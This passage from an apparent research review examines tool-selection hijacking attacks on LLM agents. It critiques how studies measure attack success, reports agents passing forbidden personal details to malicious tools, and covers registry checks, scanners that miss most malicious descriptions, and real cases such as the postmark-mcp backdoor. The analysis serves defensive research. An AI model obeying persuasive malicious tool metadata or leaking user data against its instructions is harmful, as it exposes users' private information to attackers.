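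Sneh and colleagues also divide by all queries, and mention failed tool calls as one reason baseline selection rates can fall below 20%. The baseline for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was 18.9% per tool, which accounts for 94.5% of queries across five tools, so about 5% seem to have produced no countable choice. Excluding them would raise ToolTweak's rate on that model from 48.7% to around 51.5%, if calls failed equally often during the attack.

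Dai and colleagues define ASR as the percentage of test samples for which the agent selects a malicious tool instead of the targeted legitimate one. Taken literally, this definition uses all test samples as the denominator, as in the first row of the table. Their tuning procedure already distinguishes the four possible outcomes. If they also published the share of test queries that had each outcome, readers could calculate any of the three versions of ASR.

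Mo and colleagues define ASR differently for AMA, as the proportion of attacker-controlled tools that the agent successfully invokes. If each run contains one such tool, this equals the share of runs in which the agent calls it. But their agents can call several tools in a run, so a success doesn't mean that the malicious tool replaced a legitimate one, since it may have run as an extra step.

*When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (2026), a study of agents that use MCP, has the narrowest definition. It counts a "misbinding" when the user's request is intended for one legitimate provider and the client directs it to an attacker's tool. Someone who asks their own bank's tool for a balance is wronged if another provider's tool gets the request, but someone who asks for tomorrow's weather may not care which of five services answers. Most hijacking studies use requests like the one about weather,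 where selecting the attacker's tool isn't by itself a mistake.

### Correcting for the starting point

An ASR of 80% means less if the agent would have chosen the tool 70% of the time anyway. For ToolTweak, Sneh and colleagues correct for this with normalised improvement, which is the gain divided by the largest possible gain. The same calculation works for other studies that include a usable comparison text.

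| Test | Before | After | Gain in points | Normalised improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolTweak on DeepSeek | 20.2% | 81.6% | 61.4 | 77% |
| ToolHijacker on GPT-4o, space pictures | 5% | 99% | 94 | 99% |
| AMA on Gemma 3 27B, targeted | 83.6% | 95.6% | 12.0 | 73% |

Each row uses a different kind of "before" text. For ToolTweak it is the tool's original metadata, and for ToolHijacker it is only the functional part of the description. For AMA it is already an attack, in which a language model writes attractive metadata from a single prompt without the later optimisation. An honest description might have scored far lower, but Mo and colleagues' main results don't include one.

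In the table, AMA's optimisation gained 12 percentage points and ToolTweak's gained 61, yet their normalised improvements are nearly equal because AMA started much closer to 100%. The measure becomes very sensitive to chance when the starting rate is that high. With 100 queries, one additional success changes it by 1.25 percentage points if the starting rate is 20%, but by 50 if the starting rate is 98%. At a starting rate of 100% the formula divides by zero, and Sneh and colleagues leave those cases out. Averaging the measure over many tools can therefore give great weight to a few that were already popular, so studies should report it alongside the plain before-and-after rates.

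Sneh and colleagues also use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a general measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. They compare the agent's choices with the attacker's ideal, in which every request goes to one tool. The result is 0 if the agent matches the ideal and 1 if it never picks the attacker's tool. When the ideal puts everything on a single tool, the formula reduces to a function of the selection rate s alone:

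$$D_{JS} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\log_2\frac{2}{1+s} + s\log_2\frac{2s}{1+s} + (1-s)\right]$$

A rise in the selection rate s from 20.2% to 81.6% lowers the divergence from about 0.61 to 0.10. The divergence doesn't depend on how the agent spreads its remaining choices over the other tools, so it is the selection rate on another scale and isn't independent evidence that an attack worked.

### What has to happen after selection

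For an attacker who earns money per call, as in ToolTweak's threat model, the call is already the prize, and the rival who would otherwise have received it bears the loss. For an attacker who wants data or control, more has to go right. The model must supply arguments that the tool accepts, the client must carry out the call, and the tool must then do something damaging:

$$P(\text{harm}) = \text{ASR} \times P(\text{executed} \mid \text{selected}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{executed})$$

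ToolHijacker's test measures only the first factor, since the model outputs a tool name without arguments. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026), the model also fills in the arguments and returns a complete tool call, but the experimenters run no tool and present their results as measurements of selection alone. Dai and colleagues, citing ethical grounds, built no harmful tools, so their ASR also covers only selection.

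*A2M* (2026) reports what is apparently the malicious tool's invocation rate (labelled MTIR) separately from the ASR. In tests on the model GLM-4.6, the two rates differ by up to 33 points:

| Attack goal, as labelled in the study | Invocation rate | ASR | Invocation rate with defence | ASR with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IE | 95.1% | 65.9% | 82.4% | 20.6% |
| EIC | 97.6% | 64.3% | 85.7% | 22.9% |
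| RD | 100% | 92.9% | 80.6% | 11.1% |

The defence is a form of information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts where it may go. It lowered the invocation rate by 12 to 19 points and the ASR by 41 to 82 points. Measuring only selection would have made the defence look nearly useless. The same figures suggest that a selection rate above 90% can accompany a much lower rate of completed attacks, and that the gap depends on the attacker's goal.

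### AMA's measurements of leaks and completed tasks

AMA includes both a harm and the user's own task among its outcomes. The attack begins with a language model writing a batch of tools, each with a name, description and parameter schema. The attacker tries every tool on a fixed set of queries alongside ordinary tools and records p, the share of queries for which the agent picks it. The model then writes a new batch from each tool, and the attacker ranks the results by

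$$V = p + \lambda\,(p - p_{\text{parent}})$$

where p_parent is the selection rate of the version from which the new one descends, and λ sets how much improvement counts. With λ = 0.5, a tool that rose from 30% to 60% scores 0.75, while one that rose from 60% to 65% scores 0.675. The procedure therefore ranks the first tool higher although agents pick it less often, on the idea that its line of changes is more promising. It keeps the best few tools and repeats until one reaches a target selection rate or the rounds run out.

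Mo and colleagues tested the finished tools in ten simulated scenarios, including IT operations and portfolio management, based on the Agent Security Bench (ASB) benchmark. The agents repeatedly reason, call a tool and read its result. Each agent also holds a made-up user profile with 11 personal details, such as a name, address and phone number, and its system prompt forbids it to disclose them. The ordinary tools used for tuning come from existing open-source tool-learning systems. The targeted attacker knows which tools belong to the agent's domain, such as a prescription manager in healthcare. In their main text, Mo and colleagues don't state how many suitable tools the agent could choose instead of the malicious one, so the neutral share can't be calculated.

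Besides the ASR, Mo and colleagues measure task completion, which requires the intended sequence of steps, correct tool calls and a coherent answer. They also measure privacy leakage by comparing the text the tool received with the original personal details. They call this measure a normalised edit distance (the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, scaled by length), but they treat higher values as worse leaks, so it must measure similarity. The table gives the results without defences.

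| Model | Targeted: task completion | ASR | Leakage | Untargeted: task completion | ASR | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.42% | 95.58% | 94.69% | 99.30% | 83.10% | 81.49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.67% | 94.80% | 94.80% | 98.75% | 76.55% | 76.45% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 97.08% | 94.54% | 92.63% | 85.10% | 38.95% | 38.53% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.86% | 81.43% | 81.12% | 46.30% | 23.10% | 22.99% |

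Leakage is almost as high as the ASR in every row. An agent that called the malicious tool nearly always passed it the requested personal details, despite the instruction in its system prompt. Of the 11 details, only credit card numbers were a notable exception. In separate tests, the tools also obtained much of the users' queries and of the system prompts. This is the best evidence in the hijacking literature that selection can lead directly to a leak, at least when the parameter schema requests private data and nothing outside the model checks the call. The profiles were synthetic and the scenarios simulated, so the leaked data appeared only in the arguments the model wrote, and no real service received it.

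In their abstract, Mo and colleagues describe the effect on the user's task as negligible. High completion rates on three models in the targeted setting support this, but the main results don't include completion rates for agents without an attack. GPT-4o-mini completed only 46.30% of tasks in the untargeted setting, and without that baseline we can't tell whether it was already poor at these tasks or the malicious tool disrupted them.

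An attacker who wants to go unnoticed needs the leak and the completed task in the same run. The separate averages for ASR and task completion only set limits on how often both happen. If the ASR is a and the completion rate is c, both as percentages of the same runs, the share of runs with both lies between a + c − 100 (or 0, if that is negative) and the smaller of a and c. For Gemma in the targeted setting, the limits are 94.0% and 95.6%, so nearly all successful attacks left the task intact. For GPT-4o-mini in the untargeted setting, they are 0% and 23.1%, which is too wide a range to tell how often successful attacks left the task intact.

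With MCP, some agents had identical completion rates and ASRs in the untargeted setting. Qwen's completion rate fell from 85.10% to 27.33%, the same as its ASR, and Llama's fell from 98.75% to 58.56%, also the same as its ASR. If the legitimate tools had been working, the agents should have completed some tasks with those tools alone, so completion should have exceeded the ASR. The matching figures suggest that runs without a call to the malicious tool failed. Mo and colleagues interpret the lower ASRs of Qwen and GPT-4o-mini as moderate protection from MCP. But these ASRs may equally reflect agents that often failed to make any useful call, in which case the attack succeeded in nearly every run that worked. The scoring rule may also link the two measures, since they are identical on all four models for an older attack that gives the agent a direct order.

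### Running real tools

*OverServe* (2026) uses stricter controls to measure a different harm, wasted tool calls. The attacker's tool and prompt are meant to keep an agent calling tools while a background job is unfinished. In the search for an attack, a candidate qualifies only if the agent calls the crafted tool, the run passes checks on the user's task, and the number of calls reaches a threshold. *OverServe* compares three medians: C_c with the attack and a pending job, C_q with the same attack and a finished job, and C_0 with the original task and tools and a pending job.

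$$\alpha_0 = \frac{C_c}{C_0}, \qquad \alpha_q = \frac{C_c}{C_q}$$

If the medians were 60, 12 and 10 calls, α_0 would be 6 and α_q would be 5. The ratio α_0 compares the attack with ordinary use under the same conditions, and α_q is used to check that the added calls appear only when the job is pending, not whenever the crafted tool is present. The experimenters then fix the chosen tool and prompt, run them again independently, and report those runs separately, which ToolTweak does not do.

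Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) test a wider range of attacks in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, running working legitimate and malicious tools through MCP. They criticise ASB, the basis for AMA's scenarios, for being limited to a simulated environment. MSB has 65 tasks across ten scenarios, with 405 tools and about 2,000 attack instances. Its 12 attack types cover the agent's planning, its tool calls and its handling of tool replies.

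Only some of the attacks in MSB are tool selection hijacking. In one, the malicious tool has a name similar to a legitimate tool's, and in another, its description adds a promotional statement to the legitimate text. Other attacks succeed when the agent gives a tool information the tool shouldn't have, or follows a planted instruction to do something harmful, such as stopping a running program. Because what counts as success varies among these attacks, the highest ASR that Zhang and colleagues report, 75.83%, isn't directly comparable with ToolHijacker's 96.43%.

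MSB also measures how well agents perform their tasks during an attack, and combines this with the ASR into a score called Net Resilient Performance. This is sensible, since an agent that never calls a tool would have a perfect ASR of 0% but be useless. However, very different agents can get the same combined score, and the difference would matter to someone who lets an agent handle medical records. For example, if the score were simply the completion rate multiplied by the share of attacks resisted, an agent that completes 90% of its tasks and resists half the attacks would score 45%, and so would one that completes half its tasks and resists 90% of the attacks.

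## How precise are the percentages, and do they replicate?

An attack success rate (ASR) from 700 queries is normally precise to within a few percentage points, provided each query is an independent test of the attack. In these experiments the attack is the malicious description, and Shi and colleagues tested only seven of ToolHijacker's descriptions with the 700 queries for each dataset, or ten with the 1,000 queries in the NDSS version.

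The unit of replication is whatever an experimenter must add to get new evidence, and it depends on the question. To test whether GPT-4o selects one particular space-picture tool, an experimenter can rephrase the request. Testing whether ToolHijacker works as a method requires another task and a newly optimised description. The published averages are claims about the method, so the sample size is closer to seven or ten tasks than to 700 or 1,000 requests.

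### Effective sample size

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household, whose answers tend to agree. They correct for it with the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\text{design effect}}$$

Here n is the total number of queries, m is the number of queries per task, and ρ measures how similar outcomes are within a task. If ρ is 0, the outcomes for two phrasings of one task are no more alike than those for two queries from different tasks. If ρ is 1, a description works on every phrasing of its task or on none.

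With m = 100 and an assumed ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7. The 700 queries then provide about as much information as 23 independent ones, and the 1,000 queries in the NDSS version about as much as 33. The table gives 95% confidence intervals (the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well) for the gradient-free attack on GPT-4o. They are calculated with Wilson's method, which works well for rates near 100%.

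| Version and dataset | ASR | Interval if all queries were independent | Interval with ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, MetaTool | 96.43% | 95–98% | 80–99% |
| First version, ToolBench | 85.14% | 82–88% | 66–94% |
| NDSS version, MetaTool | 96.7% | 95–98% | 84–99% |
| NDSS version, ToolBench | 88.2% | 86–90% | 73–95% |

The value ρ = 0.3 is an assumption, and the intervals depend heavily on it. With ρ = 0.05, the 700 queries would be equivalent to 118 independent ones. The published totals limit ρ a little. In the first version, GPT-4o failed to pick the malicious tool for 25 of the 700 MetaTool queries. If all 25 failures fell on one task, that task scored 75%, the other six scored 100%, and ρ is about 0.25. If the failures were spread evenly, ρ is close to 0. So 0.3 is probably too high for MetaTool. On ToolBench, GPT-4o failed 104 times, which is enough for one task to have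 failed completely, so ρ could have almost any value.

Another check needs no value for ρ. On MetaTool, there were too few failures in the first version for any task to have scored below 75%. But seven out of seven tasks scoring at least 75% is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a method that scores below 75% on up to 35% of tasks. For ten out of ten, the limit is 26%. Both limits assume that the tasks were drawn at random from everything an attacker might target, but Shi and colleagues designed them.

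With ρ = 0.3, doubling the phrasings to 200 per task would raise the effective sample only from 22.8 to 23.1. Spreading the original 700 queries over 70 tasks, with ten phrasings each, would raise it to 189, but the attacker would then have to optimise 70 descriptions instead of seven. Using eight target models doesn't enlarge the sample of descriptions, since each model saw the same ones.

In the first version of the ToolHijacker paper, the attack's 59-point lead over PoisonedRAG on MetaTool is far too large to be due to chance, but its 5-point lead on ToolBench could be. The gradient-free and gradient-based attacks differ on ToolBench by five queries out of 700 (85.14% against 84.43%).

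### Side experiments on a single task

Most of ToolHijacker's ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, use only the space-picture task and GPT-4o, even in the NDSS version, which expanded the main experiment to ten tasks. Most settings were therefore tested with one optimised text and 100 phrasings of the task.

This task was also an easy one. Shi and colleagues varied B, the number of new wordings that the attacker's model proposes for each text it is revising, and counted the calls to both of the attacker's models:

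$$\text{calls} = (B + B \times m') \times \text{iterations}$$

where m′ is the number of shadow queries, five in this case. With B = 2, the default, the search took 12 calls. One iteration costs 2 + 2 × 5 = 12 calls, so it ended after the first round. The same arithmetic gives a single round for B = 3, 4 and 5, and only B = 1 needed five rounds. The ASR was 99 or 100% every time. An experiment in which the first or second wording already works can't show whether the later rounds of the search are any use, and a harder task might have separated the settings.

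The gradient-based method succeeded less easily on the same task, so its ablations could show larger differences. It minimises the sum of three penalties, which are for failing to produce the whole target output, failing to produce the tool's name, and unnatural text. Removing either of the first two lowered the ASR from 95% to about 55%, and removing the third lowered it to 5%. Drops of 40 or 90 points on 100 phrasings are too large to be explained by query sampling. However, one of these searches may just have ended in a poor text, which a second run from a different starting point would have shown.

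In their conference slides, Shi and colleagues present it as a general trend that the ASR falls as k rises and increases with the number of tools in the shadow setup. Both findings come from this one task. The ASR fell markedly with k only when the shadow setup had few tools. At the default of five shadow tools, the gradient-free attack's ASR rose with k at first and then levelled off at 99%.

### How many tests are behind TSA's percentages?

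Dai and colleagues collected 144 tools for TSABench, gave each a task, and set aside three of every ten queries for testing, which should make 432 test queries. The reported percentages don't fit that number. For example, TSA's ASR with 20 tools is 80.14%, but the nearest values that 432 queries can produce are 80.09% and 80.32%.

Most of the percentages fit a total of 141 queries. The main result of 88.65% would be 125 successes, and 80.14% would be 113. Most rates from the automated detectors are multiples of 1/47 (2.12%, 4.25%, 8.51%), and 47 descriptions with three test queries each make 141. Judging from this arithmetic, the main results seem to cover about a third of the collected tools. The description of the dataset doesn't explain the smaller number. A handful of figures fit neither total, which suggests copying or rounding errors. The 92.13% in the abstract doesn't fit 141, since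 130 successes would give 92.20%.

TSA's small test is more informative than ToolHijacker's large one. With three queries per task and the same ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1.6, so TSA's 141 queries provide about as much information as 88 independent ones. Correcting for this widens the interval around TSA's 88.65% only slightly, from 82–93% to 80–94%.

The percentages are precise enough to show that TSA works, but not to rank it against every other method. On MetaTool with ten tools, TSA succeeded on 124 queries and ToolHijacker on 117. With 20 tools, the difference was three queries. On TSABench with ten tools, the difference was 19 queries, which is harder to attribute to chance.

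TSA's ablation mixes two sample sizes. The four simplest versions scored 40%, 45%, 48.33% and 56.66%, which fit 60 queries, or perhaps 20 descriptions. The two fullest versions scored 74.46% and 88.65%, which fit 141. If the 60 queries differed in difficulty from the 141, part of the rise from 40% to 88.65% comes from the change of sample. The 40% score also suggests that plain rewording gives a copied tool no advantage, so that control is less reliable than it looks.

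### The GAPMA re-run

Before using GAPMA as a baseline, Dai and colleagues tried to reproduce its published results. GAPMA is the stealthier form of the MPMA attack, in which GPT-4o rewrites a description as advertising. Wang and colleagues had tested MPMA on eight MCP servers and five models, with ten queries per server, so the score for each server and model can only change in steps of ten percentage points. Dai and colleagues used four of those servers and two models. The table gives the original scores as Dai and colleagues quote them, followed by their own.

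| Tool | GPT, original | GPT, re-run | Claude, original | Claude, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0% | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| Markdown | 0% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Search | 100% | 60% | 0% | 50% |
| HotNews | 0% | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| Average | 25% | 62.5% | 25% | 85% |

Over all eight cells, the average rose from 25% to about 74%. Only one cell stayed the same, and one fell by 40 points. Ten queries give only a rough estimate of the true rate. A score of 0 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 28%, and 9 out of 10 with one as low as 60%. Even so, chance variation in the queries can't explain differences this large, so something else must have changed.

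Both teams used the same client, Cline, but several other things differed between their tests. Dai and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 because they no longer had access to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o wrote new queries from the original templates. Dai and colleagues also generated new malicious descriptions, and because a language model writes and selects GAPMA's text, the wording may differ between runs. The change of Claude model can't explain why the average in the GPT columns more than doubled. The remaining possible explanations are the new descriptions, the new queries, any difference in the competing tools, and any changes to the hosted GPT model.

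Dai and colleagues conclude that they reproduced GAPMA and that their implementation does better than the original. The scores support only the narrower claim that their version isn't a weak one, at least on these tools. The original scores were a bad predictor of the new ones, including which tools were easy to attack. A single GAPMA percentage for one server and one model is therefore of very little use in predicting what the next team will find.

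Later results from the same team add to the doubt. In TSA's main test, GAPMA scored below 46% on both benchmarks against Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 74% in the re-run. The main test used a different model, tools and client from the re-run. Dai and colleagues attribute GAPMA's low scores to its limited set of rewriting rules, but GAPMA had scored 90% and 100% in Cline with the same rules.

### ToolHijacker and AMA in other hands

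ToolHijacker's score against Llama 3.3 70B on MetaTool was near-perfect in the original study, but 15 to 22 points lower when Dai and colleagues ran the attack. They used the same model and took the tools from the same source, though much else differed.

| | ToolHijacker's own test | Test by Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ASR | 99.71%, or 99.6% in the NDSS version | 84.39% with 5 tools, 82.97% with 10, 80.14% with 15, 78.01% with 20 |
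| Malicious descriptions | 7, or 10 in the NDSS version | Apparently 47 |
| How tools get into the prompt | A retriever picks the 5 most similar | The imitated tool, the malicious tool and random fillers |
| Suitable legitimate tools in the prompt | Up to 4 | 1, plus any among the fillers |
| Output the model must give | One tool's name | A tool call with arguments, or a direct reply if no tool is needed |
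| Accuracy without an attack | 99.6% (NDSS version) | 91.27% |
| Model used to tune the text | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |

The longer tool list explains only a small part of the drop, because the ASR had already fallen to 84.39% with five tools. The malicious tool usually had only one suitable competitor in the new test, which should have raised the ASR.

The output format may better explain the gap. Shi and colleagues' prompt forces the model to choose a tool, whereas an agent that may reply directly can choose none. Without an attack, Llama 3.3 70B missed the correct tool for about 9% of queries in the new setup, compared with 0.4% in the original. If the attack lost successes at the same rate, that would explain about half of the gap. This estimate is rough because a malicious description can lead the model to choose the malicious tool for queries where it would have missed the legitimate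 one.

The choice of tasks may account for some of the rest. Dai and colleagues' 82.97% corresponds to 24 failures among 141 queries. Suppose these came from eight task descriptions that failed on all three of their queries, while the other 39 always worked. A sample of ten tasks from such a population would include no failing task about 15% of the time, and a sample of seven about 27% of the time. An experimenter with so few tasks could report almost 100% in good faith. This explanation wouldn't work if the 24 failures were scattered over many descriptions.

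A second team's results support the claim that ToolHijacker usually works, but not the 99% figure. With that team's own tasks and prompt, the model used for tuning chose ToolHijacker's tool for about four in five requests. Against four models that the attacker hadn't used, the ASR with ten tools ranged from 42.55% on a Qwen coding model to 88.65% on GPT-5.

AMA, the attack that evolves attractive metadata, also scored lower in later tests. On Llama 3.3 70B, Mo and colleagues had reported 94.80% when the attacker knew the agent's domain and tools, and 76.55% otherwise. Dai and colleagues measured 73.05% on TSABench and 53.90% on MetaTool with ten tools. They ran AMA's original code with its default settings, so a faulty copy is an unlikely cause. However, Mo and colleagues' agents could call several tools in a run, while the agent in the TSA test had to choose only one, from a list that included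 a legitimate tool made for exactly that task.

### Baselines run by a competitor

Nearly every comparison between attacks comes from a team that developed one of them. This can bias the results even when the researchers are honest, because they know their own method's weak points and adjust it until it works, but run the other attacks with default settings in conditions those attacks weren't designed for.

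Dai and colleagues adapted one of TSA's baselines from AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark. They describe the original as planting an instruction in a tool's description, inside a tag that marks it as important, but their version puts only the legitimate description inside the tag. Because it contains no planted instruction, its 48.22% on TSABench measures the effect of the tag and is little evidence of how well planted instructions work. PoisonedRAG had a similar handicap in ToolHijacker's tests. Shi and colleagues attribute its low scores to the fact that it optimises for one phrasing of a request, while ToolHijacker optimises for several.

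Dai and colleagues took some care to make the comparison fair. They used AMA's own code, gave AMA a separate run for each tool, chose GAPMA's best-performing advertising style and tested GAPMA before relying on it. For ToolHijacker, they describe the procedure and use the same tuning model as Shi and colleagues, but don't mention a comparable check against the published scores. A check would have been most useful here because ToolHijacker is the strongest competing method to TSA.

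TSA may be hard for an outsider to re-run because its reported settings are inconsistent. Its search stops after it produces successful descriptions for a set number of consecutive rounds. Dai and colleagues give that number as three in their settings, but in their ablation they report that seven was best and that with three, a language model acting as a detector flagged 54% of the descriptions. The main results list 0% for that detector, so they can hardly have come from the stated setting unless one of the figures is a mistake. The number of queries used for tuning is also given as seven in one place and five in another.

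The tuning of TSA could also have raised its score. The researchers compared several settings by ASR, but each task's ten queries were split into seven for optimising and three for testing, which left none for choosing settings. They could have used the tools outside the 47 for this, but the description of the experiments doesn't specify which tasks they used for tuning. If they chose settings on the test queries, the final ASR is biased upward for the same reason as ToolTweak's best-round scores, though probably by less.

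### Randomness between runs

A language model usually picks each word at random from a list of likely ones. The temperature setting controls how often it departs from the most likely word, and at a high temperature the same prompt can lead to different tools on different attempts. Neither Shi and colleagues nor Dai and colleagues give the target model's temperature in their experimental settings. Because of this randomness, Dai and colleagues ran their language-model detector 20 times and averaged the results, but they don't describe doing the same for the ASR.

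One of ToolHijacker's ablations may have repeated a measurement by accident. Shi and colleagues compared two ways of scoring similarity in the retriever, cosine and dot product, and report that the dot product raised the gradient-based attack's ASR from 95% to 97%. But OpenAI scales this retriever's vectors to length 1, so both scores rank the tools identically. If the malicious text was also the same, GPT-4o received the same prompts twice, and the two extra successes in 100 queries were noise. Noise that small casts little doubt on the large effects, but it weakens any conclusion drawn from a two-point difference.

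The choice of malicious text matters much more. Shi and colleagues tuned eight versions of the space-picture description, each with a different shadow model, and tested them all on GPT-3.5 with the same task and 100 phrasings. The ASR ranged from 75% to 100%. Some of that spread must reflect the quality of the shadow models, but quality doesn't explain all of it, since the two weakest scores came from Llama 3 8B and the much larger Llama 3 70B. Running the full optimisation several times with one shadow model would show how much is luck, whereas asking the target model the same question again would only retest the same text.

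Other teams can separate the effect of the tool descriptions from that of the experimental setup if they have the exact descriptions. Dai and colleagues published theirs in the supplementary material, along with the prompts and data. Another team could run those descriptions in ToolHijacker's setup, or ToolHijacker's descriptions in Dai and colleagues' setup, to see whether the success rate depends on the description or the prompt around it. The GAPMA re-run changed both the descriptions and the queries, and for Claude the model as well, so it doesn't show which change raised the success rate from 0% to 90%.

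## How would a malicious tool reach an agent's tool library?

In almost all the experiments described so far, a researcher or a script puts the malicious tool in the agent's library. An agent can't select a tool that nobody has installed, so the resulting attack success rate (ASR) applies only to users whose agents already have the malicious tool. Dai and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own attack, TSA, and of the attacks they compared it with.

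The TSA researchers also published a harmless version of their server on an MCP platform. They simulated a user in the Cline client and reported an attack success rate of 100%. They don't give the number of requests or the competing tools, so this figure is hard to compare with TSA's other results. The exercise showed that an outsider can get such a server listed, but it didn't test whether the platform would catch harmful code or whether strangers would find and install the server.

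### The exposure chain

An attacker has to publish the tool, and the tool has to survive the registry's checks. A user or administrator then has to find it and install it, and it must still be there when a relevant request comes along. For a user who makes one such request, the risk is

$$P(\text{selected}) = P(\text{published}) \times P(\text{survives} \mid \text{published}) \times P(\text{found} \mid \text{survives}) \times P(\text{installed} \mid \text{found}) \times P(\text{present} \mid \text{installed}) \times \text{ASR}$$

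Here is an example for 100,000 users. All the probabilities are invented, though 90% is close to what several hijacking studies report.

| Step | Hypothetical probability | Expected number of users remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker publishes the tool | 100% | 100,000 |
| The tool survives the registry's checks | 50% | 50,000 |
| The user comes across it | 2% | 1,000 |
| The user installs it | 10% | 100 |
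| It is still present when the user makes a relevant request | 80% | 80 |
| The agent selects it | 90% | 72 |

Under these assumptions, an ASR of 90% corresponds to a risk of 0.072% per user, averaged over whether the registry removes the tool in time. If it does, nobody is at risk, but if it doesn't, the expected number of victims is 144.

A description with a perfect ASR would raise the total only from 72 to 80, while persuading twice as many people to install the tool would double it. The ASR matters even less if users keep the tool for a long time. Suppose each exposed user makes ten relevant requests with independent outcomes. Even with an ASR of 45%, the agent would select the malicious tool at least once for 99.7% of these users. Halving the ASR would halve the income of an attacker who earns money per call, but it would hardly reduce the number of people who lose data at least once.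 In practice, a description that fails on one phrasing of a task tends to fail on others, so a lower ASR would protect more people than this calculation suggests.

### What registries check

The official MCP Registry, which is still in preview, stores metadata that points to software hosted elsewhere, such as on npm, the main public store of JavaScript packages. It verifies that publishers own the namespace they use (the first part of the server's name). Someone who logs in through GitHub can publish only under a name that contains their GitHub account, and a company must prove that it controls a web domain to use that domain in a name. Publishers must also prove that they own the package. For npm, they do this by adding the server's registry name to the package, according to GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers*.

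These checks establish who published a server, but not what it does. An attacker can pass them without any deception by opening a GitHub account and publishing a package under it. The MCP Registry leaves security scanning to the package stores and the marketplaces that copy its listings. Its *moderation policy* advises consumers to assume "minimal-to-no moderation".

The policy only partly covers tool selection hijacking. The maintainers remove malware and spam, and one of their examples of spam is a description stuffed with marketing copy and attached to an unrelated implementation. They don't remove servers that do the same thing as other servers. A working weather tool with a very persuasive description would therefore seem to be allowed unless someone finds harmful code in it. The maintainers also remove servers that someone submits repeatedly under different names, but an attacker can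 put several malicious tools on one server.

GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* describes a 2026 flaw in the registry's ownership check for container images, which are programs packaged with everything they need to run. When the image store limited lookups, the registry accepted a new listing without checking who owned the image.

In *Automatic Red Teaming LLM-based Agents with Model Context Protocol Tools*, He, Li and colleagues inspected several other marketplaces and found that some mainly index code hosted on sites such as GitHub. Judging by the public submission process, these marketplaces didn't uniformly require strong proof of the publisher's identity, signed code or manual review.

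He and colleagues also generated malicious tool descriptions and ran two scanners on them. MCP-Scan flagged about 11.1% of the tools, and A.I.G flagged 23.4%. If a marketplace relied on either scanner alone, more than three-quarters of these tools would get through. The descriptions were meant to corrupt a tool's inputs or the agent's reading of its output, so the rates may differ for text that only promotes a tool. The generation method also rewrites any description that its built-in check flags, which makes the text harder to detect than a careless attacker's would be.

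A curated catalogue can add stronger controls. Docker labels each image in its MCP catalogue with the exact version of the source code and signs it, so users can check where it came from. Docker also lists auditing by agents and publisher trust levels among the catalogue's protections. A signature makes it hard to swap the code secretly after a review, but it doesn't remove a persuasive sentence that was already in the reviewed version.

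An enterprise allowlist limits employees to approved servers, which should bring the probability of installing an unlisted tool close to zero, however persuasive its description. Dai and colleagues object that attackers can bypass or spoof such lists, as happens with Python packages, but they did not test this. Their objection is stronger for a list that only matches names than for one that fixes the publisher and version. An allowlist also concentrates risk, because an administrator who approves a malicious server by mistake may expose the whole company.

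### Who finds and installs the tool?

Metadata can also affect whether a tool gets installed, because people read it before they install a server. Dai and colleagues recruited 20 people online and asked them to rank an honest description and five attack descriptions of the same tool, from 1 for the most suspicious to 6 for the least. The honest description averaged 4.03 and TSA's averaged 4.00, while ToolHijacker's, which openly orders the agent to choose the tool, averaged 2.68. A description tuned only for a high attack success rate may therefore be installed less often. But the participants had to rank one description as the most suspicious, while people browsing a marketplace aren't prompted to look for suspicious text.

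Few figures are available on how installations are distributed among servers. If most users install only a handful of well-known servers, they are very unlikely to find a new one, and an attacker would do better to compromise a popular server than to publish a new one. Counts of malicious listings don't show how often those servers are installed, because a registry can list thousands of entries that hardly anyone installs.

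Download counts are a poor substitute for data on actual use. The security company Koi reported that postmark-mcp, a malicious email server discussed below, had 1,500 downloads a week. It assumed that 20% were in active use and estimated that about 300 organisations were affected. Koi calls this a guess. Attackers can also manipulate the counts. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a 2026 campaign on ClawHub, a marketplace for add-ons to the OpenClaw agent, in which attackers inflated download counts and ratings to push their entries above legitimate ones.

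### What happened in the documented cases

In September 2025, someone published an npm package called postmark-mcp that copied the real MCP server of Postmark, a service for sending email from software. A later version added one line that secretly sent a blind copy of every email to the attacker. Postmark confirmed that it had no connection with the package and had never published its own MCP server on npm.

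The postmark-mcp package was clean for two days at most before version 1.0.16 added a backdoor. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the first version to 15 September and the last to 17 September. Koi, which discovered the backdoor, counts 15 clean versions before it and presents the case as a slow betrayal of trust, but the dates don't support a long wait. Paubox, an email company, puts total downloads at 1,643 before the package disappeared.

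Snyk reproduced the full program, and none of its four tools has a description, so persuasive metadata did not influence the agent's choice. The model would have seen names such as "sendEmail" and plain labels such as "Recipient email address". The package's name and short summary, which mentions an "official SDK", may well have reassured the people who installed it. Once it was the only email tool in the library, the agent had few alternatives.

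The ClawHub campaign, known as ClawHavoc, involved agent skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. To publish one, an attacker needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old. Counts of malicious skills vary:

- *ASTELD* (2026) reports 341 among 2,857 skills in a first audit by Koi, or 12%, and later at least 824 among more than 10,700, or about 8%. It credits the second count to the security company Bitdefender, whereas *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) describes it as an update to Koi's audit.
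- *Towards Secure Agent Skills* gives at least 1,184 skills from just twelve accounts, one of which published 677. *ASTELD* has the same total but attributes 354 skills to a single attacker.
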